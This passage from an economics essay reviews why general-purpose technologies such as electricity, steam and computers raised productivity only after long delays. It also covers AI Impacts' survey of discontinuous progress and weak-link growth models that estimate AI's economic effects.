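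Damron's records of North Carolina cotton mills support this explanation. Electricity became the usual source of power in new mills before it did in existing ones. Of the 136 mills that entered the industry after 1919, only 19 did not use electricity, and three of those had moved into an old factory. In 1929 North Carolina's mills bought 77 percent of their power as electricity, compared with 41 percent in Massachusetts, where the industry was older.

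**Electricity was expensive or unavailable.** In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, so electrifying often meant buying a power station as well as motors. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of motor capacity. Steam turbines had made large power stations cheaper, and alternating current could carry their output over long distances. Once state regulation had largely replaced regulation by individual towns, utilities could also join their networks into regional ones and attract more investment. Their prices fell substantially in real terms from about 1914 to 1917.

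**Engineers had a lot to learn.** Before 1885 most motors produced less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors, on sale from 1892, were cheaper and simpler than direct-current motors, but worked badly when their speed changed. They became more useful as factories bought specialised machines that needed only a narrow range of speeds. The machines had to change too. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to unit drive, and in 1928 a textbook still described built-in motors as a trend.

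Engineers also had to recognize the benefits of unit drive. In the 1890s most advised against it for all but the largest machines because it required so much motor capacity. They focused on power costs rather than the gains in production. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer recommended group drive for many purposes. Manufacturers also needed help to achieve the gains, so from 1905 the Detroit Edison Company lent them motors and sent engineers to help install them, free of charge.

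Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year were moving to the United States. The war interrupted this mass immigration, and new laws ended it in the early 1920s. After 1920, real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Employers now had more reason to save labour and keep reliable workers. Such workers were especially valuable in an electrified plant, where a mistake at one machine could disrupt the flow of production.

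Unlike the others, this last cause had little to do with electricity. David and Wright argue that the surge was so large because two mostly independent developments came together. If they are right, the timing was partly coincidence, and the forty years were not simply the time it took to invent and build what electric motors needed.

Damron also attributes some of the delay to a shortage of finance. In 1915, factories owned by corporations were much more likely to use electricity than those owned by individuals, mostly because the corporations had more capital invested. Larger mills also electrified sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more output.

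### A comparison with Britain and Japan

Britain offers a test of these explanations because its power network developed later. Small local companies dominated its electricity supply until Parliament created the Central Electricity Board in 1926. The Board built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. If a lack of cheap power was slowing factories' productivity growth, that growth should have picked up later in Britain than in America.

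British manufacturing TFP grew faster in 1929–1937 than in 1924–1929. Across both periods it grew by 1.9 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent before the First World War. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of manufacturing industries, reversing a trend that went back to 1856. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Britain could adopt a mature technology without repeating all the experiments of the country that had developed it.

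The size of the gain is harder to explain. Britain's gain of 1.9 percent was far below America's 5.3 percent, although wages in both countries had risen about 4.5 percent a year relative to wholesale prices between 1913 and 1924. Expensive labour alone therefore did not produce a surge, which weakens the simplest version of the argument about immigration.

David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of coping with high wages, and that American schools prepared workers better. Employers wanted people who could read, calculate and keep learning new routines, and high schools were producing more of them. In Britain, apprenticeships were declining and nothing had replaced them. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Britain also had an overvalued currency and had lost many of its export markets, either of which could have held its factories back.

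In Japan, electrification began before factories had finished mechanising. Small motors let workshops that could not afford steam engines replace hand looms with power looms. By 1930 Japanese manufacturing was more fully electrified than American manufacturing, although it depended entirely on borrowed technology. Its TFP growth rose from 2.2 percent a year in 1908–1920 to 4.3 percent in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2 percent. This looks like a milder version of the American surge, but an older set of estimates shows Japanese manufacturing productivity growing more slowly in the 1920s than in the years before and after, so the resemblance depends on which estimates are used.

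### Faster gains near cheap power

National averages may hide places where electricity raised productivity quickly. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) looked for such places in census data on manufacturing in large American urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early hydroelectric plants sold cheap power, but only over short distances. If that power raised productivity, nearby industries that used a lot of energy should have gained the most.

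The researchers therefore tested whether the productivity gap between industries with high and low energy needs changed more in counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant than in counties farther away. This design removes the effects of anything that helped a whole county, such as a good river, or a whole industry, such as a new product.

Near the power plants, output per worker in energy-intensive industries had risen 4 percent relative to other industries by 1900, and about 11 percent by 1920. The advantage lasted until 1940. Comparing industries nationally, without regard to location, shows no gain until 1930. The national figures could therefore show a long delay even though gains came quickly wherever power was cheap.

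Factories near the plants also reorganised quickly. Within about ten years, those in energy-intensive industries had more capital per worker, relatively fewer skilled craftsmen and more low-skilled production workers. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the price or absence of electricity, rather than the difficulty of reorganising production.

A missing invention could arrive quickly, as it did at a mill in Columbia, South Carolina. The riverbank was too steep for the mill to use the water's power mechanically. In 1893 General Electric proposed driving the mill's machines with alternating-current motors at least six times as powerful as any the company had built, and the mill was running on them by 1894.

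The earliest gains are the least certain. The main analysis uses a 1912 map of hydroelectric plants, even to explain what had happened by 1900. Using the 44 plants listed in 1900 instead gives much noisier results, though they still show gains by 1920.

The effect also looks too large to come from electric motors alone. The estimates imply that using 1 percent more electric power, relative to output, raised output per worker by 1.5 percent. Cheap power may have helped energy-intensive industries in other ways, or the single year of detailed data on electricity use may understate how much electric power they adopted.

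If the finding holds, it mainly changes the explanation for the delay. A regional power network is a complementary innovation, like a new factory layout, and most of the country had to wait for one. But the two explanations lead to different expectations about other technologies. If reorganisation is the bottleneck, every company has to go through it, however cheap the technology becomes, whereas if the bottleneck is supply, companies may adapt within a few years once they can get the technology at a low price.

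### How much did reorganisation contribute?

Damron followed 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926 and compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified, using the other mills to account for general changes over time. Electrification raised output per worker by about 10 percent and total factor productivity by about 9 percent.

Mills that used only electricity produced about 11 percent more per worker than mills without it. Mills that combined electricity with steam or water produced about 1 percent more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This fits David and Wright's claim that old equipment limited the benefit of new motors, although mills that electrified completely may have differed in other ways.

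Damron tested several other explanations for the gain. Electrified mills had more spindles and more power per worker, but these differences explained little of the gain. The mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and there was no clear sign that they made more valuable cloth. He concludes by elimination that the mills must have arranged their machines better, because the records do not describe the layouts or distinguish group drive from unit drive.

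A gain of 9 percent is substantial for one mill but small beside the national surge in manufacturing TFP, which at 5.3 percent a year amounts to 68 percent in a decade. Electric motors' share of drive capacity rose by 25 percentage points between 1919 and 1929. If a quarter of manufacturing switched to electricity and gained 9 percent, TFP in the whole sector would rise by only about 2 percent. Damron found that in other industries, output per worker rose by about 25 percent when a factory electrified. Even if TFP rose that much in the factories that switched, it would rise by only about 6 percent across the sector.

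Most of the surge must therefore have come from somewhere else. Factories that already had electricity may have gained much more when they moved from group drive to unit drive, as Devine's account suggests. Alternatively, most of the gains may have come from assembly lines, better management and a more stable workforce. Nobody collected comprehensive data on which factories used which system, so the surviving statistics can't settle the question. Devine inferred from debates among engineers, the design of machine tools and the growth of utilities that unit drive became the most common system only after the First World War. His inference is reasonable, but it is only indirect evidence for a central step in the explanation.

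### Doubts about the general pattern

Other critics question whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was Electricity a General Purpose Technology?*, tested the idea with patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s. If a technology prompts innovation in many sectors, later patents in many fields should cite its patents. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not fit this pattern.

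The patent-citation test has two weaknesses. Factories had been using electric motors for about forty years by the 1920s, so these patents may describe refinements rather than the basic advances. Patent citations also miss much of what mattered in this case, because a manager who puts machines in a better order has made a complementary innovation but is unlikely to patent it.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, pose a more serious challenge. They compared manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and found no general boost to productivity as electricity spread. If a productivity surge followed electrification in some countries but not others, electrification was not enough by itself to cause one.

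David and Wright could accept this, since they already argue that the effect depends on schools, management and the labour market. But that defence makes their theory hard to test, because any surge can be explained by the complements being in place, and the absence of a surge by a missing complement. For the theory to rule anything out, David and Wright would have to specify the necessary complements in advance. The British timing is therefore the strongest evidence for the theory, because the date of the national grid gives an independent reason to expect a later improvement.

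David also answered critics who thought electrification and computerisation had too little in common for a useful comparison. In the late 1990s economists had three explanations for the weak productivity growth of the computer age: statistics were missing some of the gains, people had expected too much, or the gains needed more time. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (1999) argued that the transition to a new general-purpose technology tends to produce all three effects, so the explanations do not compete. This is a fair answer to anyone who insists on a single cause, but it also makes the theory compatible with a wider range of evidence and so, again, harder to refute.

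The history of electrification shows that weak productivity growth is poor evidence against a new technology. In 1919 electric motors supplied more than half of the power for American factory machinery, yet anyone judging them by output per unit of capital would have called them a failure. But David and Wright warn against assuming that a surge must follow a slow start. Technologies that never become important also show little effect on productivity at first.

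The case also does not establish a standard length for the delay. David (1989) emphasised in *Computer and Dynamo*, an earlier and longer version of his argument, that such transitions depend on particular events and on the path already taken. For example, David and Wright suspect that the First World War postponed investment in unit drive, leaving American factories with more to catch up on in the 1920s. Without the war, the same technology might have produced an earlier and more gradual rise in productivity.

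## Steam, computers and surveys of many technologies

Factory electrification may be famous partly because it is such a clear example of delay. To see whether it was typical, economists have compared it with steam and computing, and other researchers have measured how quickly dozens of technologies spread or improved. Long delays are common, though newer technologies have spread faster. A technology's performance can also suddenly improve by centuries' worth of progress, often without changing the economy much.

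### Steam

Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines, and James Watt patented a much more efficient one in 1769. In 1800 Britain still got more than three times as much power from water as from steam, and steam didn't catch up until 1830.

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, used growth accounting to estimate how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker. He added up two effects. Workers had more steam power to use, which he measured by multiplying the growth of horsepower per worker by the share of national income that the engines earned. Steam power also became cheaper, which he measured as the money saved relative to national output.

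Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker from the stationary engines that drove factories and mines grew 3.9 percent a year. Income from the engines made up 2.2 percent of national income, so this increase in horsepower per worker added about 0.09 percentage points a year to growth. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in 1900 prices. Across 9.66 million horsepower, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84 percent of national output. Spread over 40 years, the saving added another 0.05 points a year, for a total of 0.14.

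With railways and steamships included, steam's contribution to annual growth was:

- 0.01 percentage points in 1760–1800
- 0.02 points in 1800–1830
- 0.20 points in 1830–1850
- 0.41 points in 1850–1870
- 0.31 points in 1870–1910

Steam's contribution to growth in British output per worker peaked about a century after Watt's patent. By Crafts's figures, output per worker was then growing a little over 1 percent a year, so steam supplied about a third of that growth. It supplied almost none during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution.

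Steam horsepower per worker rose by 4 to 5 percent a year in every period, but before 1800 income from steam engines was only 0.1 percent of national income, too little for the growth in steam power to affect the total. Even in 1870, mining and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any.

Early engines burned too much coal to be worth using in most places. A Newcomen engine needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour and a Watt engine 12.5. High-pressure engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Cornish tin mines adopted high pressure early because coal was expensive in Cornwall. Lancashire's cotton mills had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so high pressure did not pay there until a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. After 1850, physicists' new theory of heat explained why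 high pressure saved fuel, and engineers put much more effort into high-pressure engines.

This delay differs from the one in electrified factories, which came from slow reorganisation. For most purposes, a good steam engine did not yet exist for mill owners to reorganise around. If a technology improved faster than steam did, it could avoid much of this kind of delay, though the need to reorganise might still slow its adoption.

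Steamships had the same problem. Early ones needed so much space for coal that they had little left for cargo, and in 1870 a voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was still unprofitable. By the 1890s, more efficient engines and cheap steel hulls had made it profitable to steam from Britain to the Far East. Railways affected productivity much sooner. The first major line opened in 1830, and railways supplied 0.16 of the 0.20 percentage points that steam added to annual growth over the next two decades. However, they had this effect so quickly only because engineers had already spent more than a century improving the steam engine.

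Railways at first increased the demand for horses in the United States, according to the newsletter Roots of Progress (2024), because trains carried goods over long distances but horses still had to haul them between the station and the farm or house. An agricultural census in 1860 remarked on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damages the soil, so farmers kept ploughing with horses until the petrol tractor spread in the twentieth century, two hundred years after Newcomen's engine.

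Growth accounting can overstate steam's importance, because without steam engines investors would have put their money into something else, such as canals, and earned nearly as much. Counting only the savings from cheaper steam power and transport lowers the peak contribution from 0.41 points to about 0.21. But growth accounting can also understate steam's importance, because it leaves out benefits that the engine's owner did not pay for. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and may have helped factories and industrial towns grow. Neither correction moves the peak to an earlier date.

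### Computers and Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had spent heavily on computers in the 1970s and 1980s, yet productivity growth had slowed. Some economists blamed the 1973 oil crisis for the slowdown, but Edquist and Henrekson (2006) point out in *Technological Breakthroughs and Productivity Growth* that this can't explain why growth stayed low after oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. Kishtainy notes that people now raise Solow's puzzle about AI.

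Productivity growth then picked up. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, whose figures Crafts uses for comparison, estimated that American output per hour grew by 1.36 percent a year in 1974–1990, 1.54 percent in 1991–1995 and 2.43 percent in 1996–2001. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment together contributed 0.68 percentage points of this growth in the first period, 0.87 in the second and 1.79 in the third.

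Computing therefore accounts for the whole acceleration of the late 1990s. It also supplied half of productivity growth in the earlier years, when Solow saw no effect from it. That contribution was already larger than steam's at its peak, so the slowdown that puzzled him must have come from the rest of the economy. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, also concluded that computing's contribution was relatively large before 1995. In his later paper, he suggests that the real paradox may be why people expected so much of computers so soon.

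The way statisticians measure prices makes computing's contribution look somewhat larger relative to steam's. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's but is twice as good, American statisticians record a fall in price, and so a rise in the amount of computing that companies bought. Nobody has made consistent adjustments of this kind for steam engines. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.2 points a year to computing's contribution, too little to change the comparison.

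The American surge ended around 2004, when productivity growth fell back to roughly its pace before 1995. It stayed low through the 2010s. Kishtainy mentions two common explanations for weak growth in this century: poor demand after the financial crisis, and the economist Robert Gordon's argument that inventors had already made the easiest breakthroughs. The crisis began in 2008, so it can explain why growth stayed low but not why it first slowed. Anyone judging computers' effect on productivity would have been too pessimistic in 1987 and too optimistic in 2000.

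### Did companies gain by reorganising?

The closest parallel to the redesigned factory is a company that changes how it works in order to use computers. In 2000, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt reviewed case studies and company data and concluded that such changes strongly influence how much a company gains from its computers.

The changes are also expensive. Edquist and Henrekson cite an estimate by Brynjolfsson and Shinkyu Yang that each dollar of computer hardware comes with about ten dollars of spending on things like new business systems and training. Accountants usually treat this spending as a running cost rather than an investment, so it lowers measured productivity at first, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve. The tenfold figure comes from stock-market values, however, and well-run companies may both buy more computers and have higher valuations for other reasons.

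Europe's experience also suggests that access to computers was not enough to speed up productivity growth. European companies could buy the same computers, but productivity growth in the European Union slowed in the late 1990s while American growth sped up. The gap was about 1.1 percentage points a year, of which 0.9 came from retailing, wholesale trade and finance, which use computers rather than make them. Edquist and Henrekson suggest that American laws and institutions adapted faster. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it against other differences between the two economies.

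### Comparing steam, electricity and computing

Edquist and Henrekson estimated that steam took about 140 years to raise productivity growth substantially, while electricity and computing each took 40 to 50 years. The table gives approximate dates for these technologies and lists railways and steamships separately because their timing differed.

| Technology | First practical use | Wide adoption | First measurable effect on productivity |
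|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines in British industry | 1712, in mines | After 1830, when steam overtook water power | After 1850 |
| British railways | 1830, first major line | Early 1850s, main routes open | 1830–1850 |
| British steamships | 1838, first Atlantic crossing under continuous steam | 1880s and 1890s | Slight in 1850–1870, clearer after 1870 |
| Electric motors in American factories | About 1883 | 1919, over half of drive capacity | 1920s |
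| Computers in the United States | 1951, first commercial machines | 1980s | 1974–1990 in growth accounting, 1995 in overall growth |

The delays depend heavily on the starting date. Edquist and Henrekson get 140 years for steam by starting with Newcomen, but about 85 by starting with Watt. If the high-pressure engine was the real breakthrough, the delay was only 20 to 40 years. For computing, they start with the invention of the transistor in 1947. Starting with the first microprocessor in 1971 would cut the delay to about 25 years.

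The starting date is also unclear for AI. A delay of 40 to 50 years would have ended between 1996 and 2006 if counted from 1956, when researchers founded the field, but would end between 2062 and 2072 if counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Predicting the timing of AI's effects from the historical average therefore requires an independent reason to choose one starting date.

Electrification and computing also differed in how fast productivity grew in the industries that made the equipment. During the surge of the 1920s, TFP in the American electrical machinery industry grew only 3.5 percent a year, well below the manufacturing average. Output per worker in American factories making computers and office machines grew 31 percent a year in 1996–2000, compared with 4.5 percent in manufacturing overall.

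Some of this contrast comes from the statistics. In Sweden, the price of common electric motors fell about 70 percent in the 1920s, while consumer prices fell 37 percent, so the real price of motors roughly halved. Edquist found that, adjusted for the motors' quality, output per worker in the Swedish electrical machinery industry grew about 12 percent a year. Productivity in making electric motors may therefore have grown much faster than the official American figures suggest.

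But measurement can't explain the whole contrast. Finland, Germany and Britain did not adjust computer prices for quality in this way, yet their producers of computing and communications equipment also grew unusually fast. Edquist and Henrekson conclude that computing probably did improve much faster than steam engines or electric motors. In the 1990s, then, one industry progressed very rapidly while most others grew at fairly ordinary rates. AI companies could likewise speed up enormously for years before the effect becomes obvious elsewhere.

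### How quickly technologies spread

Three technologies are too few to establish a general rule. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

Historical records rarely show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Their model assumes that use rises steeply at first, because each new version of the technology adds a lot, and more gradually later. If two countries' curves have the same shape but one runs 20 years behind the other, the later country's adoption lag is 20 years longer. If the curves have the same timing but one is lower, both countries adopted the technology at the same time, but one used it less.

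Adoption lags varied widely. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) reported an average lag of 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. They also found that newer technologies had spread faster throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers or modern globalisation. Differences in when countries adopted technologies accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in their income per person.

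Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, they estimate an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 117 years for the mechanical spindles that spin cotton, 51 for the telephone, 49 for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. It was about 1.1 percent shorter for each year later that a technology was invented, which adds up to a reduction of two thirds over a century.

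The lags measured for the most recent technologies are probably too short. Data that end in 2023 can't show a lag of more than 14 years for a technology launched in 2009, and countries that still lack the technology are left out of the average. The data for mobile networks also count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. And 4G was easy to introduce because phone companies already had masts and customers already had phones.

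Newer technologies do not always spread quickly. Solar power took 56 years on average and electric cars 37, but these lags depend partly on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, but Americans were already driving electric cars around 1900. Differences between technologies explain about twice as much of the variation in lags as differences between countries do. A technology that runs on equipment people already own can spread in a few years, whereas one that needs new equipment or infrastructure may take decades.

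AI software so far belongs mostly to the first group, since people can use it on the phones and computers they already have. That helps explain how it reached more than a billion users so quickly. Robots would belong to the second group.

Adoption lags also measure only when a technology arrives, and it may not be used much at first. Fink and colleagues find that developing countries that have adopted a technology use it, on average, only about 53 percent as intensively as rich countries do. Among technologies invented before 1990, newer ones had shorter adoption lags but wider gaps in use. The gap has closed for mobile networks, and developing countries now use 4G more intensively than rich countries do.

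Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that differences between countries in their use of a typical technology shrink by about 4 percent a year, which halves them in about 17 years. These differences have shrunk three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The faster spread of newer technologies is one of the best-supported findings in this literature, and it is a reason not to apply the 40-year delay of electrification directly to AI.

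### Counting sudden jumps

Studies of diffusion look at how technologies spread, but the dispute over takeoff also concerns how abruptly they improve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) searched history for discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps above an existing trend.

AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years since the last record. If a record that had been rising by two units a year rose by 200 in five years, that was 100 years of progress and a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if they judged the new record to be clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the old trend.

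The researchers examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a discontinuity of at least ten years and 15 contained a large one, but many of these trends were too irregular to say what anyone should have expected. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- The Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC, was worth more than 1,000 years of progress in the height of buildings.
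- The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was worth about 400 years in ship size.
- The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth about 2,100 years in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.
- The second cable, in 1866, was worth about 1,300 years by the same measure.
- The Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918, was worth about 230 years in the altitude that a man-made object had reached.
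- The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was worth about 350 years in the speed of carrying a military load across the ocean.
- The George Washington Bridge, opened in 1931, was worth more than 100 years in the length of a single span.
- Nuclear weapons, in 1945, were worth about 7,000 years in explosive power per kilogram.
- The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was worth about 500 years in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic.
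- A ceramic called YBCO, in 1987, was worth 140 years in the temperature at which a material can conduct electricity without resistance.

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that the chosen measure did not capture. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but none could set an Atlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Grace thinks an observer who followed the speed of rockets could also have predicted the missile's jump, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean.

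AI may produce jumps like this. A system that does nine tenths of a job well may be of little use if nobody can do the remaining tenth separately. Once the system can do that tenth too, the amount of work it can take over may jump, even though its abilities improved smoothly. Forecasters could see the jump coming if they measured the system's underlying abilities as well as the jobs it can complete.

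The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve predicted infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, yet it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. People should therefore be cautious about extending accelerating curves for AI too far.

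Trends in AI contained few jumps. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the boom in neural networks, was not a jump of that size in image recognition either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### How common are jumps?

Twelve of AI Impacts' 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large and robust discontinuity. This share probably overstates how common such jumps are among technologies in general, because AI Impacts went looking for them. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the search began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been discontinuous. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit.

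The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by starting from a Wikipedia list of the history of technology, whose editors presumably did not have discontinuities in mind. He looked at 50 technologies and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list. He guessed that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, so he put the probability that a technology ever has a large and robust jump at roughly 10 percent. For technologies that do have one, he estimated the chance of it happening in any given year at about 1 percent.

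Sempere's list is more representative, but he has less evidence about each technology. He relied mostly on Wikipedia and his own judgement, and he admits that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. But his approach includes advances for which nobody has good numbers. For example, AI Impacts did not count the printing press as a large and robust discontinuity in the price of books, because the earlier price trend was unclear. Sempere considers that a serious omission.

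Both counts suggest that big jumps are uncommon but not extremely rare. Sempere raised his estimate for AI to about 30 percent but said he had no principled way to make the adjustment. His rates also come from periods when people did all the research, so they are weak evidence of what happens once AI does it.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons, the exception Christiano concedes, are the strongest example of a jump that mattered. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT are needed to match one kilogram of it. That rating rose from roughly 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

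The rating's rise from 0.5 to 2 was two doublings, or one every 500 years. At that rate, the rise from 2 to 4,500, about eleven more doublings, would take some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' own figure, based on more detailed data, is about 7,000 years. If the rating instead rose by the same amount each year, it would take about three million years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear sign that early nuclear weapons gave more explosive power per dollar than conventional explosives, though it describes the evidence as weak. The Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, much of it spent on huge plants to enrich uranium and produce plutonium.

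AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference may arise because people care more about cost than about power per kilogram. They search hard for small savings and usually find them, which keeps the cost trend smooth, while large gains in power per kilogram can remain undiscovered. This resembles Christiano's argument about competition between AI companies.

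But in 1945 one aircraft became able to destroy a city, which no government could have achieved by loading the same aircraft with cheaper explosives. A jump in one kind of performance can therefore change the balance of power even if the economic trend stays smooth. This supports Yudkowsky's objection to using economic measures to detect a takeoff.

The bomb also arrived without the usual cheap, weak early versions. Most technologies are bad investments at first and improve until somebody finds them worth building. Nuclear weapons seem to have been worth building before anyone knew they were possible, as AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

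With AI, by contrast, companies have known for years that more capable systems would be valuable, and they have sold many intermediate versions, so a jump for the same reason looks less likely. It could still happen if researchers discovered an unexpected method when there was already enough computing power to exploit it.

The Manhattan Project also shows that complementary innovation does not always take decades. The bomb needed an entire new industry, which the United States built in about three years. The only customer was the government, which wanted the bomb urgently, could pay almost any price and did not have to persuade thousands of firms to change how they worked. A government could build data centres or power stations for AI in a similar way, but would find it much harder to make hospitals, courts and small businesses reorganise that quickly.

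### From better performance to economic growth

None of the ten jumps led to a comparable jump in world output, and several had almost no economic effect. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years, until its owners sold it and it was used to lay the second telegraph cable. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city, and its shells carried little explosive. YBCO set its record in 1987, but power grids still make little use of superconductors.

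The first Atlantic cable took about 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words, so the measured gain in speed helped only people with short, urgent messages. The cable failed after about a month, and eight years passed before another one worked.

World output has accelerated abruptly only on very long timescales. AI Impacts found two such accelerations, both ancient, and even the faster one took a thousand years. A later period nearly qualified as a third, because output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 after not doubling in the previous 1,200. But output had already doubled within the 1,200 years before 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. The estimates for early periods are rough, and AI Impacts has flagged an error in the spreadsheet behind its search.

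Performance can therefore jump while economic effects lag, and the length of the lag depends on who has to adopt the technology. Nuclear weapons and long-range missiles mattered within a few years because a handful of governments wanted what these weapons could do. Steam, electricity and computers affected the economy only as thousands of businesses, each with its own costs and old equipment, found uses for them. A sudden advance in AI could affect warfare or AI research quickly and most other work slowly.

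## Growth models in which the slowest tasks limit output

A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet American income per person still grows by about 2 percent a year, as it has for 150 years. Charles Jones, whose research equation underlies the models of AI research described earlier, attributes this contrast to weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). These are essential tasks whose slow improvement limits total output. For example, computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

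The economist Michael Kremer put this idea into a growth model in 1993. He named the model after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 although the rest of the shuttle worked.

### If software were free

In weak-link models, total output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ (sigma), is below one. Total output therefore stays finite even when some tasks are done in unlimited amounts, as in the earlier example of capital and cognitive labour.

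Suppose AI made software, which accounts for about 2 percent of American output, free and unlimited. When σ is 0.5, one divided by total output equals a sum of terms, one for each kind of task, and each term is larger when its task is scarcer. If output starts at 1, software's term is 0.02 and the other terms add up to 0.98. Unlimited software reduces its term to zero, so output rises to 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent.

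More generally, if a group of tasks has a share *s* of output and nothing else changes, making those tasks unlimited multiplies total output by

(1 − *s*)<sup>−σ/(1 − σ)</sup>.

The table shows the result for different shares and elasticities.

| σ | Software (*s* = 2%) | Half of output (*s* = 50%) | Nearly everything (*s* = 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.19 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.35 | 3.6 |
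| 0.5 | 1.02 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 16 | 160,000 |

The elasticity σ matters so much because it sets the exponent, which is 0.25 when σ is 0.2, 1 when σ is 0.5 and 4 when σ is 0.8. The higher σ is, the more easily businesses can make up for a shortage of other inputs by using more software. The exponent grows without limit as σ approaches one, and if σ equaled one, unlimited output of a single task would make total output infinite.

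The gain also rises more than proportionally with the share of output. At an elasticity of 0.5, increasing that share from 2 percent to 50 percent raises the gain from 2 percent to 100 percent.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula to all work that a person could do remotely with a computer. They put this work at a third of output and set σ at 0.3. An unlimited amount of it would then raise output by slightly less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar gain from Jones's essay, 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of all inputs. The formula gives this number when σ is 0.2.

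These calculations leave out what the replaced workers do next. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, the other half of the economy would have twice the inputs, and output would rise by 138 percent instead of 19. That assumption is too optimistic, since few accountants could immediately work as electricians or nurses. But replaced workers would eventually do other work, so the formula understates the long-run gain from automating a large part of the economy. For software, accounting for this adds only about two percentage points.

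Economists can't observe σ directly, so Jones and Tonetti infer its range from studies of how easily businesses substitute machines for workers. One review of this literature argues for an average elasticity of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. Businesses can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks, which makes machines and workers look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are, so the true σ should be lower than these estimates.

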